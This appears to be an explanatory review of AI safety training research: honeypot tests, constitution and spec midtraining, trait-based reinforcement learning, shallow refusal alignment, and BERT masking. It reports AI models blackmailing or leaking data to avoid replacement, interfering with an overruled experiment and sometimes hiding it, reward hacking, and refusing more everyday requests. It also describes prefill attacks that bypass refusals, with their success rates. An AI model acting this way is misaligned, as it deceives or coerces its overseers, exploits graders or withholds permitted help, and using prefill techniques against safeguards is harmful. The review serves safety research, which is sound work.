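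The most efficient dataset looked much less like the tests. In it, users ask for advice on ethical dilemmas, often ones where they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. In one example, a power-grid security architect asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval. The model only gives advice and has no goal of its own at stake. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations matched the result of training on the 85-million-token honeypot set.

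Producing the advice data took several steps:

1. Claude took a section of Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should think and behave, and invented a dilemma related to it.
2. It drafted the user's message and then rewrote it to sound more natural.
3. It answered with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
4. It reviewed the whole conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit that section better.

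Kutasov and colleagues then tested the method with individual steps removed. Skipping the rewrite of the user's message gave a misalignment rate of 2%, within the margin of error of the full method, but skipping the rewrite of the answer gave 19%, barely below the untrained model's 22%. Conversations about ethical dilemmas therefore did little without the revised answers, even though the first drafts were written under an instruction to follow the constitution. Claude Sonnet 4 did the rewriting, so a model prone to blackmail when acting as an agent could still produce data that largely corrected the problem. These results give a developer with a fixed budget a good reason to spend more on revising answers than on collecting more prompts.

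### How training near the test can hide a problem

A honeypot test contains only a few scenarios, so failures on it matter mainly as evidence that the model would fail in other situations too. Training on similar scenarios can lower the test's failure rate without reducing failures elsewhere, and the developer can then no longer rely on the test to reveal them.

Anthropic trained one of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on synthetic honeypots, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training. The experimental models showed a similar pattern on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of behaviour. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead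 of models trained on either size of honeypot set.

Training directly on a test's distribution can make sense when the problem is narrow. Kutasov and colleagues give the example of a model vulnerable to one jailbreak. They object to training on the distribution of honeypot tests because they see blackmail as a symptom of a broader failure.

Even a test kept out of the training data can become less reliable if it is also used to choose between datasets. Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their datasets and compared them by honeypot score, so the best-scoring versions may suit those scenarios better than others. Results from tests not used in the selection deserve more weight.

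In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for failures in new scenarios. In one, a research agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment, but the project lead has overruled it and the experiment is about to start. Claude Opus 4.5, which had scored 0% on the earlier agentic misalignment tests, interfered without permission in 8 of 20 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5. All four Claude models told the team what they had done. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11.

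Open interference is much less serious than blackmail, but the earlier tests gave no sign of it. The counts are rough. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures, and they adjusted this scenario while testing it on a few models, especially Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Rates for those two may therefore be higher than in a scenario that wasn't adjusted using them.

A model's result on one alignment evaluation only weakly predicts its result on another. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of alignment evaluations. The average rank correlation between two evaluations was 0.107, where 1 would mean that they ranked the models identically. This is higher than chance would produce, so the evaluations have something in common, but it is far too low for a good result on one to replace running the others.

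### Teaching the principles through documents

If a model reverts to what it learned in pretraining when its safety data don't cover a situation, a developer can try to change what it reverts to. Kutasov and colleagues did this by having a language model write synthetic documents that resemble pretraining data, such as blog posts, podcast transcripts and stories. They trained the target model on these documents as in pretraining, then applied ordinary chat fine-tuning.

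Their first experiment used 14 million tokens of fiction about AI systems that behave as the constitution describes. Training on these stories significantly reduced misalignment, even though they weren't about blackmail or the other honeypots. A larger set, which combined stories with documents about the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The 65% starting rate is higher than the earlier 22% because these runs began with a base model and tested only blackmail, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly.

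Kutasov and colleagues found that more documents helped at every dataset size they tried, up to about 350 million tokens. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories showed an AI handling ordinary difficult conversations and narrated how it set boundaries or dealt with self-criticism. The researchers don't know whether this emphasis on psychological health was necessary, or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked.

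Kutasov and colleagues also tested the effect of format by turning each document into a chat in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant replies with the document's content. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution more accurately than models trained on the chats, and invented less about it. They suggest that a model learns most of its facts from documents, and that question-and-answer training on unfamiliar facts may teach it that the assistant makes things up. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values, which depend more on behaviour.

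Models that scored better on questions about the constitution also tended to blackmail less. However, they did not fully identify with the character they had read about. Even Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what it thinks itself.

### Model spec midtraining

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, studied how such documents affect the safety fine-tuning that comes after them. Their method takes its name from the model spec, a developer's written description of how a model should behave, and from midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. It works as follows:

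1. The developer writes a spec that gives principles and the reasons for them.
2. A language model writes a varied collection of documents discussing the spec.
3. The pretrained model learns to predict these documents.
4. The developer fine-tunes it on conversations that show the behaviour the spec calls for.

The method addresses an ambiguity in training examples, which can fit more than one explanation. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on the same chats about cheese, in which the assistant preferred, say, cream cheese to Brie. They had first trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics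 and culture.

Probability gives a rough picture of why. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be two values that explain the training examples $D$ equally well, so that $P(D \mid v_1) = P(D \mid v_2)$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(v_1 \mid D)}{P(v_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(v_1)}{P(v_2)}$$

However many examples there are, they provide no evidence for one value over the other, so which one the model adopts depends on what it learned beforehand. A neural network doesn't carry out this calculation, but the result of the cheese experiment matched what the calculation predicts.

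Li and colleagues then tried the method on a safety problem. Their fine-tuning data were single-turn conversations, but in the test the model acted as a company's email agent that discovered it might be replaced and could do harm to prevent this, for example by leaking company data. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning reduced misbehaviour from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning, without the midtraining, left the rates at 48% and 14%.

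Midtraining also reduced the amount of fine-tuning data needed to reach the same result. With 41 million tokens of documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times fewer examples, and Qwen3-32B about 60 times fewer. When the examples included reasoning, Qwen3-32B needed only about 10 times fewer, and with up to 80,000 such examples it came close to zero misbehaviour with or without midtraining. Harder tests might still show a benefit from midtraining, but a developer who already has plenty of good reasoning data may gain little from the documents.

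The test was also closer to the training than its format suggests. The spec specifically covered self-preservation and protecting one's goals, and explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The email scenario tests exactly these points. The result shows that principles can carry over from documents and chat to tool use, but it is weaker evidence about harms that the spec's writers did not think of.

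Li and colleagues also compared ways of writing a spec. They started with five rules, then either explained the values behind them or added more detailed rules, keeping the two versions the same length. Both versions led to less misbehaviour than the bare rules. Explanations were better at preventing the model from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify a harmful act. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with extra rules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

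### OpenAI's contrary result

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reported much weaker effects. OpenAI trained one copy of a pretrained model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which AI systems face a choice and act well. It trained a second copy on a matching set in which they act badly, and a third on neither set. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training so that it would not obscure the effect of the documents.

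On multiple-choice questions much like the documents, the three models scored in the expected order, though the differences were small. The order did not hold on tests less like the documents. On seven chat evaluations, the model trained on documents about good behaviour clearly beat the one trained on documents about bad behaviour only once, and did worse on another. Both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that documents about alignment may make the subject more prominent to the model whether they show good or bad behaviour. On agentic tests, which included chances to break rules secretly and coding problems that could be passed only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

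The designs differ in several respects that could account for the disagreement:

| | Documents | Later training | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Discussion of Claude's constitution, with stories about well-behaved AI | Generic chat examples | Blackmail scenarios | 65% to 19% |
| Li and colleagues | Discussion of a spec and its reasons | Chats showing the behaviour in the spec | Email agent facing replacement | 68% to 5% and 54% to 7% |
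| OpenAI | Scenarios in which an AI acts well or badly | Reasoning and coding, with no safety training | Broad chat tests, secret rule-breaking, impossible coding tasks | No consistent advantage for the good documents |

The amount of data is an unlikely explanation, since OpenAI used about eight times as many tokens as Li and colleagues did in their data-scaling experiment. The content of the documents is a more likely one. OpenAI's documents described AI systems in particular situations, while the other two sets stated general principles and attributed them to the assistant being trained.

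Later training probably matters too. Li and colleagues found that documents and fine-tuning together had a much larger effect than either alone, and OpenAI's models had no safety fine-tuning for the documents to influence. Safety examples can't be essential in every case, because Kutasov and colleagues saw a large drop in blackmail after training on mostly generic chat data. But they did not follow this with long training on reasoning and coding. When they continued training a small Claude model with reinforcement learning, the benefit of the documents lasted, but the environments were about harmlessness and so encouraged the same behaviour as the documents.

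The results also conflict partly because the tests differed. The one chat evaluation on which OpenAI's good documents clearly beat the bad ones was a version of the blackmail scenario, the test on which Anthropic had found its large effect, so the two companies' results conflict less than their headline findings do. Documents seem to help most when they explain principles, when safety examples follow, and when the test covers topics in the documents. There is little evidence that they can replace safety training, or that their effect would last through a long run of reinforcement learning on unrelated tasks.

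### Wider environments and rewards for broad traits

In reinforcement learning, a developer can also widen coverage by changing the prompt and leaving the reward alone. Kutasov and colleagues started with environments in which a user makes a harmful request, usually with a short system prompt or none. They added descriptions of tools and wrote longer, more varied system prompts, some of which were meant to make the harmful request seem acceptable. They left the user's message unchanged, and the tools were never useful for answering it.

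Mixing in these environments made the model improve faster on the honeypots. The gain was small but significant, even though the model never had to use a tool during training. A likely reason is that safe behaviour had come to depend on the bare chat format, and the new prompts reduced that dependence. Because the tool descriptions and the system prompts changed together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Still, the change is easy to make for a developer whose safety data are all chat.

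Jagadeesh and colleagues varied the situations and rewarded fifteen general traits in them, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about serious risks. They had a language model write difficult conversations involving these traits in twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with its own criteria for a good response. In one, a director wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes, and a good response avoids updating the whole fleet at once.

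These conversations replaced 5% of the data in an otherwise standard reinforcement learning run. Compared with a model trained with the same compute on only standard data, the new model did better on 44 of 53 outside evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

A stricter test of transfer used only conversations about health for training. The model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, 14 of them significantly, and got significantly worse on one. On coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Training on every domain except health and science also improved results on health evaluations, so overlap in subject matter can't explain the gains.

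When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations. Rewarding the traits improved seven. Similarly, removing the rewriting step from Anthropic's advice data kept the situations but lost most of the benefit. In both experiments, well-chosen prompts achieved little unless the training target also reflected good judgement.

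Some of the improvement came with a higher refusal rate, which rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% on everyday chats. Refusing can be the right answer to many alignment tests, but more refusals in everyday chats make the model less useful to ordinary users. The extra refusals don't account for most of the gains, since the new model also did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when compared only on questions that both models answered.

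The model might also have become better at noticing tests. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used conversations from real traffic, which should be harder to recognise as tests. The model improved on 14 of these, but the average gain across all 16 was only 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. The real conversations may have left less room for improvement, but 3.6 points is probably the better estimate of what users would notice.

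OpenAI has not released its training data or environments, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026) built their own for *Beneficial Trait RL*. They reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, but found much weaker effects on Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. They suspect that their synthetic data were not good enough for these two models, and that newer models have less room to improve. The evidence for the method is good on OpenAI's own models, but will remain uncertain for other models until someone distinguishes between these explanations.

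### When varied training favours reward-seeking

More varied reinforcement learning may also encourage reward-seeking, in which the model tries to work out what the grader will reward and does that, whatever the developer intended. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same total compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

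Training in more environments can favour strategies that work in all of them over tricks that work in only one. Suppose a training run has 1,000 updates, divided equally among its environments. With 10 environments, a trick that works in only one can be reinforced at most 100 times. With 100 environments, the limit is 10. A strategy that works everywhere can be reinforced 1,000 times in either case, so its advantage over the trick grows from tenfold to a hundredfold. This assumes that learning the strategy in one environment strengthens it in the others.

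*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with an earlier toy model. There, even if reward-seeking reasoning is very rare at the start, enough variety makes it dominant by the end of training. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales, which means that the variety needed follows a power law:

$$N^* \approx c\,p^{-k}$$

Here $p$ is the initial probability of reward-seeking reasoning, $N^*$ is the amount of variety at which that reasoning becomes dominant, and $c$ and $k$ are positive constants. A low initial probability therefore delays this shift but does not rule it out.

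Variety in training environments should also strengthen honesty if every grader rewards it, because honesty then works across many environments too. When a grader makes a mistake, however, a reward-seeking model can exploit it, while an honest one loses points. The danger of variety should therefore depend on how often the graders can be fooled.

Direct evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that versions of o3 from later in a reinforcement learning run sided more with their grader when its criteria conflicted with what users or developers wanted. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Both experiments varied the amount of training, so neither shows the effect of changing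 the variety of training while keeping the amount fixed.

Jagadeesh and colleagues' result gives some reason for optimism, because their varied trait training reduced reward hacking on outside tests. That training made up only 5% of the run, though, and used criteria written for each conversation, so a developer who adds many new environments with cheaper automatic graders can't assume the same outcome. Kutasov and colleagues say they would not expect their methods, which use advice data and constitution documents, to stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it. A developer can widen the range of situations in supervised examples and documents without this particular risk, because that training has no grader to exploit. In reinforcement learning, each new environment needs a check for ways to score well while doing the wrong thing.

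## Checking how far into a response safety training reaches

Better prompts and documents widen the range of situations in training, but they do little about prefix mismatch, because the training responses usually still begin with a refusal. A developer can look for this mismatch by measuring how far into a response the model's predictions differ from those it made before safety training.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) called the problem shallow safety alignment. They tested Llama-2 and Gemma models. These models are now old, but researchers still use the tests. When given 330 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI benchmark, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

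Qi and colleagues then started the responses of the base model, the pretrained version with no safety training, with a refusal. Without this opening, the base model answered 68.6% of the instructions harmfully. When its responses began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. For the Gemma base model, the same opening reduced the figure from 85.4% to 1.0%.

The base models presumably learned in pretraining that text that starts as a refusal tends to continue as one. Safety training can therefore do very well on ordinary tests just by making a few opening words more likely. These results show that this shortcut exists, but finding out whether safety-trained models rely on it requires a different test.

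### A response with probability zero

Qi and colleagues illustrate the shortcut with an extreme case. Let $h$ be a harmful response to the prompt $x$, with first token $h_1$ and remaining tokens $h_{>1}$. By the chain rule of probability, a model $\pi$ writes the whole response with probability

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Suppose safety training sets the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The product is $0 \times 1 = 0$, so the model never produces this response on its own. But training hasn't changed anything after the first token, so if someone supplies $h_1$ as a prefill, the model writes the rest with probability 1.

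Real models are less extreme, but they can fail in the same way. Suppose a model starts a harmful answer 0.1% of the time and finishes 90% of the harmful answers it starts. A test that samples one response per request gives a failure rate of 0.09%. A user who samples 1,000 responses to one request has about a 59% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, and a user who can prefill the opening gets one 90% of the time. Llama-2-7B-Chat had a weakness of this kind, and an attack that only varied the sampling settings succeeded on 54.9% of the HEx-PHI instructions.

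### The per-token test

To see where training has changed a model, Qi and colleagues compared its predictions with the base model's at each position of a harmful response:

1. They collected a harmful answer to each of the 330 instructions from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with its safeguards removed.
2. They gave both models the instruction and the first $k-1$ tokens of the answer.
3. They measured how much the two models' predictions for token $k$ differed.
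4. They repeated this at every position and averaged over the answers.

The measure in step 3 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, h_{<k}) \,\log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. A simplified example divides the tokens into those that begin a refusal and all others. If the base model gives refusal tokens a probability of 10% and the safety-trained model gives them 99%, the divergence is about 2.2. If the probabilities are 10% and 12% twenty tokens later, the divergence there is about 0.002.

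For both the Llama and Gemma models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. The models' behaviour fit this pattern. When Qi and colleagues prefilled 5 tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate rose from near zero to 42.1%. It reached 51.5% with 10 tokens, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40, so the first five tokens accounted for most of the increase.

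The test is easy to misread because a chat model differs from its base model in more than safety training. The chat model has also learned to answer questions in a certain style, which could change the opening of every response. A developer who saved the model just before safety training should compare against that version. Running the same test on harmless prompts would also show how much of the difference is specific to harmful ones.

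An early peak might also come from particular words rather than position, since words like "cannot" tend to occur near the start of a refusal. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) separates the two effects in a related comparison. It takes each token's average divergence and subtracts the average divergence at the positions where that token occurs. If "cannot" averages 1.5 and its positions average 1.2, position accounts for 1.2 and the word itself for the other 0.3.

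KL divergence also has no direction. It rises whether the safety-trained model has become less likely to continue the harmful answer or has merely changed its wording. Kumar and colleagues used a measure that avoids this by looking only at the harmful token $y_t$ that comes next:

$$\delta(t) = \log \frac{p_{\text{before}}(y_t)}{p_{\text{after}}(y_t)}$$

The two probabilities come from the model before and after safety training, given the same prompt and earlier tokens. A positive value means training made the token less likely. Across positions 20 to 100 and their three models, $\delta$ averaged 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after their own method, which orders the training examples into a curriculum. With natural logarithms, 3.3 means a typical harmful token became about 27 times less likely, so standard DPO can change predictions well beyond the opening. But making one harmful wording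 less likely doesn't stop a model from producing another, and one of the three, Yi-1.5-9B, remained vulnerable to prefills.

### Why the usual training mostly changes the opening

Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data. People who write example responses for supervised fine-tuning don't write half of a harmful answer and then refuse, because that would be an unnatural way to respond. Reinforcement learning rarely fills this gap, because a model that refuses at once seldom writes a harmful opening, so it is seldom penalized for continuing one.

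Preference data may add to the problem. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues found that what distinguishes a preferred response from a rejected one often lies in the early tokens. A reward model trained on such pairs may learn little about how a response should continue.

These explanations concern what the data leave out. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues that training would favour the opening of a response even among the tokens the data contain. The argument starts from autoregressive consistency, a model's tendency to continue whatever kind of response is under way. Because the base model can already finish a refusal once it has begun, the model learns little from the later tokens.

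The argument follows from how a network turns scores into probabilities. For each token $i$ in the vocabulary, the network computes a score $z_i$, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The softmax Jacobian $A$ gives the rate at which each probability changes as each score changes. Its diagonal entries are $p_i(1-p_i)$ and the others are $-p_i p_j$. When one token has nearly all the probability, every entry is close to zero. For example, the diagonal entry is 0.0099 at $p_i = 0.99$, compared with 0.25 at $p_i = 0.5$.

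Lyu and colleagues assume that, after some position $t_c$, the base model gives the next token in the response a probability above $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ can be made as small as one likes by going far enough into the response. The overall size of the table, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is then small:

$$\lVert A \rVert^2 \;\le\; 1 - \sum_i p_i^2 \;\le\; 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^2 \;<\; 2\varepsilon$$

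The first step holds because the eigenvalues of $A$ lie between 0 and 1, so the sum of their squares is at most their sum, which is $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$.

Training changes the parameters $\theta$, which change the scores, which change the probabilities. If the scores' sensitivity to the parameters is at most some constant $C$, the probabilities' sensitivity is at most $C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. The loss on the next token $y$ is $-\log p_y$, and its gradient is the gradient of $p_y$ divided by $p_y$. Each token after $t_c$ therefore contributes a gradient of at most

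$$\frac{C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is about $0.14\,C$. Small gradients change the model only slightly, so its predictions at later tokens stay confident after each update and the same argument applies to the next one. Lyu and colleagues prove this for a fixed number of sufficiently small steps. The result also covers DPO, because the DPO gradient combines the same token gradients from the refusal and the harmful answer.

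The proof assumes that later tokens have probabilities close to 1, but the measured probabilities are much lower. Lyu and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5. They say this supports a weaker version of the assumption, since ordinary prose can nearly always continue in several good ways and 0.5 is a high probability for one exact token.

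At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, however, the bound is $2C$, which rules out very little. Direct calculation shows that the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores has a size between $1-p_y$ and about $1.4\,(1-p_y)$. A token with probability 0.5 therefore still provides roughly half as much learning signal as one the model considered very unlikely. One Llama-2 refusal that Qi and colleagues quote is 325 tokens long, so the later tokens together could provide more signal than the opening ones. The measurements support a weaker learning signal per token later in the response, but not the nearly absent signal that the theorem describes.

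Some of the remaining signal may have nothing to do with safety, though. If the model is choosing between "request" and "question" in the middle of a refusal, training on that choice teaches it wording. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, makes a similar distinction for reinforcement learning. Let $h_t$ now stand for the expected harmfulness of the finished response, given its first $t$ tokens. Young shows that position $t$ contributes

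$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\operatorname{Cov}\big(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

to the gradient of expected harm. The covariance is zero if every possible next token leaves the expected harm the same. If the first five tokens always settle whether a response will be harmful, then no later position receives any gradient from the harm term. The usual penalty for moving away from the base model gives the later predictions a further reason to stay where they were.

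Young concludes that more data or better optimisation can't fix the problem unless the objective changes. That holds only if the opening of a response determines whether it is harmful. Responses sometimes begin helpfully and then stop short of anything dangerous, and in those cases later tokens do get some gradient. The theory also assumes that harm can be measured reliably.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers a third account. It argues that early tokens get larger gradients than later ones because they affect more predictions. But this should apply to all fine-tuning, so on its own it doesn't explain why refusals in particular depend so much on their opening.

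### When late divergence is not recovery

Young's analysis also applies to the per-token test. The model uses the same parameters at every position in a response, so training that targets the opening also changes later predictions. The divergence at position 50 can therefore be well above zero even if the model is no more likely to stop a harmful answer there.

Young therefore recommends measuring recovery directly, as the probability that the model switches to a refusal after harmful prefixes of several lengths. A developer needs to measure both recovery and divergence from the base model. If divergence is high at position 50 but recovery there is no better than the base model's, training has changed the text without making it safer. Outsiders testing a closed model usually can't compute divergence because they lack the base model, but they can measure recovery if the service allows prefills.

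*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) measured recovery on newer models. The researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to answer harmful requests at length, used the first part of each answer as a prefill, and searched the tested model's next 50 tokens for a refusal. On AdvBench, a 25-token prefill cut refusal rates from about 100% to below 10% in several models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but with a 100-token prefill it was less than 25%. The search matched stock phrases, so it would have missed responses that moved to harmless content without saying "I cannot". Models released since may also do better.

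The models could still recognise harm. When Zhang and colleagues followed the harmful text with the markers that normally open the assistant's turn, Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate rose above 95%, even after a 500-token prefill. The model could refuse that far into a response, but it did so reliably only when the context looked like the start of a new one.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reaches a similar conclusion by examining the internals of smaller models. Prefilling the response with "Sure, here is" cut refusals of harmful prompts from 100% to 3% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 100% to 15% in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium. In Qwen, a probe (a simple classifier that reads the network's activations) rated the newly answered prompts as harmful as the refused ones. The probe result is almost guaranteed by design, because the network processes the prompt before it reaches the prefill.

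In a base model that had never had safety training, blocking the early response from attending to the prefill reduced harmful content from 64% to 25% of responses. Blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left the rate at 64%. Prefilling thus seems to work mainly through the model's ordinary tendency to continue text, as Lyu and colleagues propose, rather than by switching off a special safety mechanism.

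### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, so it can consider at greater length whether a request is harmful. Training it to consider this can spread the effect of safety training over many more tokens.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, rewarded models for four things, including assessing the request's safety in their reasoning and giving an answer consistent with that assessment. When they ran the per-token test, divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the response on safety prompts and low on general prompts. The low divergence on general prompts makes a broad change of style an unlikely cause. But the training also taught a fixed pattern of assessing, refusing and suggesting alternatives, which would itself produce a lasting divergence on safety prompts. Testing whether the model can recover from a bad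 start would require prefilling its reasoning.

The critical point may move in some models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write a short assessment and a decision before its reply, and finds the divergence in that phase instead of in a refusal's opening words. Overwriting the decision could make the reply safer or less safe. Training also made the reply itself somewhat more resistant, but a few tokens still strongly influenced everything after them, which anyone able to edit the decision could exploit.

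Safety learned from another model's reasoning can also be uneven. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) examines a small Qwen model trained on reasoning written by a larger one. It averages the divergence over each whole prompt and response, then compares different responses. Unsafe responses had a lower average than safe ones, which suggests the model was relying on what it had learned before this training. The model has only half a billion parameters, and this correlation doesn't establish the cause. Still, the result shows why an average curve can mislead, since a model may have changed a lot on most prompts and hardly at all on the ones where it fails.

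### Harmful text that begins later

All the tests so far put the harmful text at the start of the response or of the reasoning. If the underlying problem is that models tend to continue whatever is under way, they should also continue harmful text that appears later. Lyu and colleagues tested this with responses that began as refusals and turned harmful partway through. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it failed to return to refusing in more than 75% of cases, even when the refusal had run for many tokens before the harmful text began.

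Like Zhang and colleagues, they counted a failure whenever no stock refusal phrase appeared in the next 50 tokens, so the true rate of harmful continuations may be lower. Still, a long refusal evidently did little to prevent these models from producing harmful text after it. Measuring depth only from the first token is therefore incomplete as a target. Training on recovery examples can help a model resist bad openings, but developers also need to test what it does when a response goes wrong in the middle.

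## Mixed masking in masked encoders and the evidence for it

BERT was trained on text containing a mask symbol that never appears when the model is used, which created a mismatch between training and use. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) reduced this mismatch by mixing three kinds of input at the positions the model had to predict, but later researchers have disagreed about whether the mixture helps.

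### The 80-10-10 rule

Masked encoders mostly serve to classify and search text. In pretraining, BERT has to predict 15% of the tokens in each sequence. If those tokens all stayed visible, the network could simply copy them, so most of them have to be hidden. Devlin and colleagues treated each chosen token in one of three ways:

- 80% of the time, they replaced it with the mask symbol.
- 10% of the time, they replaced it with a random token.
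- 10% of the time, they left it unchanged.

The network predicts the original token in all three cases. In a sequence of 512 tokens, the rule selects about 77, of which about 61 become mask symbols, 8 become random tokens and 8 stay unchanged. About 13.5% of all tokens are therefore corrupted, slightly less than the 15% that the network predicts. The other 435 tokens serve only as context.

Most of the learning comes from the masked tokens, because the network can predict them only from their surroundings. The unchanged tokens train the network to represent the word that is actually present, as it must at every position when it is used. On their own, they would teach it very little, because copying the input would always give the right answer, but the randomly replaced tokens make copying unreliable.

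A short calculation shows how. Suppose a chosen position holds an ordinary token whose probability, given the surrounding text, is $q$. Unchanged and random tokens are equally common, and a random token is any one of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, so the odds that the token is the original are

$$\frac{0.1 \times q}{0.1 \times 1/V} = Vq.$$

BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens. In Devlin and colleagues' example, "my dog is hairy" may become "my dog is apple". If "hairy" has a probability of one in a thousand in this sentence, the odds are 30 to 1 that it is the original. If "apple" has a probability of one in a million, the odds are about 33 to 1 that it is a replacement. To predict well, the network has to check every ordinary token against its context, including those at the 435 positions it doesn't predict, because nothing in the input marks which tokens are replacements.

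### BERT's own test of the rule

Devlin and colleagues pretrained versions of BERT with different masking mixtures and compared them on two tasks. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In named-entity recognition, it identifies the words in a text that name people, places or organisations. They used BERT in two ways for the second task, either fine-tuning all its parameters or freezing them and passing the outputs of its last four layers to a separate classifier.

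| Mixture (% masked-unchanged-random) | Names, frozen | Names, fine-tuned | MNLI, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80-10-10 | 94.9 | 95.4 | 84.2 |
| 80-20-0 | 94.7 | 95.2 | 84.4 |
| 80-0-20 | 94.6 | 95.2 | 84.1 |
| 0-20-80 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 83.7 |
| 0-0-100 | 94.6 | 94.9 | 83.6 |
| 100-0-0 | 94.0 | 94.9 | 84.3 |

Using only mask symbols made almost no difference on MNLI. On named entity recognition, it lowered the score by 0.5 points after fine-tuning and by 0.9 points with frozen parameters, where it was the worst of the six mixtures, below even replacing every chosen token with a random one. The table doesn't report variation between runs, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 mean little, but Devlin and colleagues had expected the gap to be larger with frozen parameters.

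Fine-tuning hides the mismatch because it trains the network again, this time on text without mask symbols, as in use, and can adjust every parameter to suit that text. MNLI's 392,000 training examples provide ample data for this adjustment. A score after fine-tuning therefore measures only the part of the mismatch that the extra training did not repair. When the parameters are frozen, the classifier has to work with whatever the network computes for unmasked text. Named-entity recognition also requires a label for each word, so it may depend more on how well the network represents individual words. That could explain why half a point of the gap remained after fine-tuning.

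### Two studies that disagree

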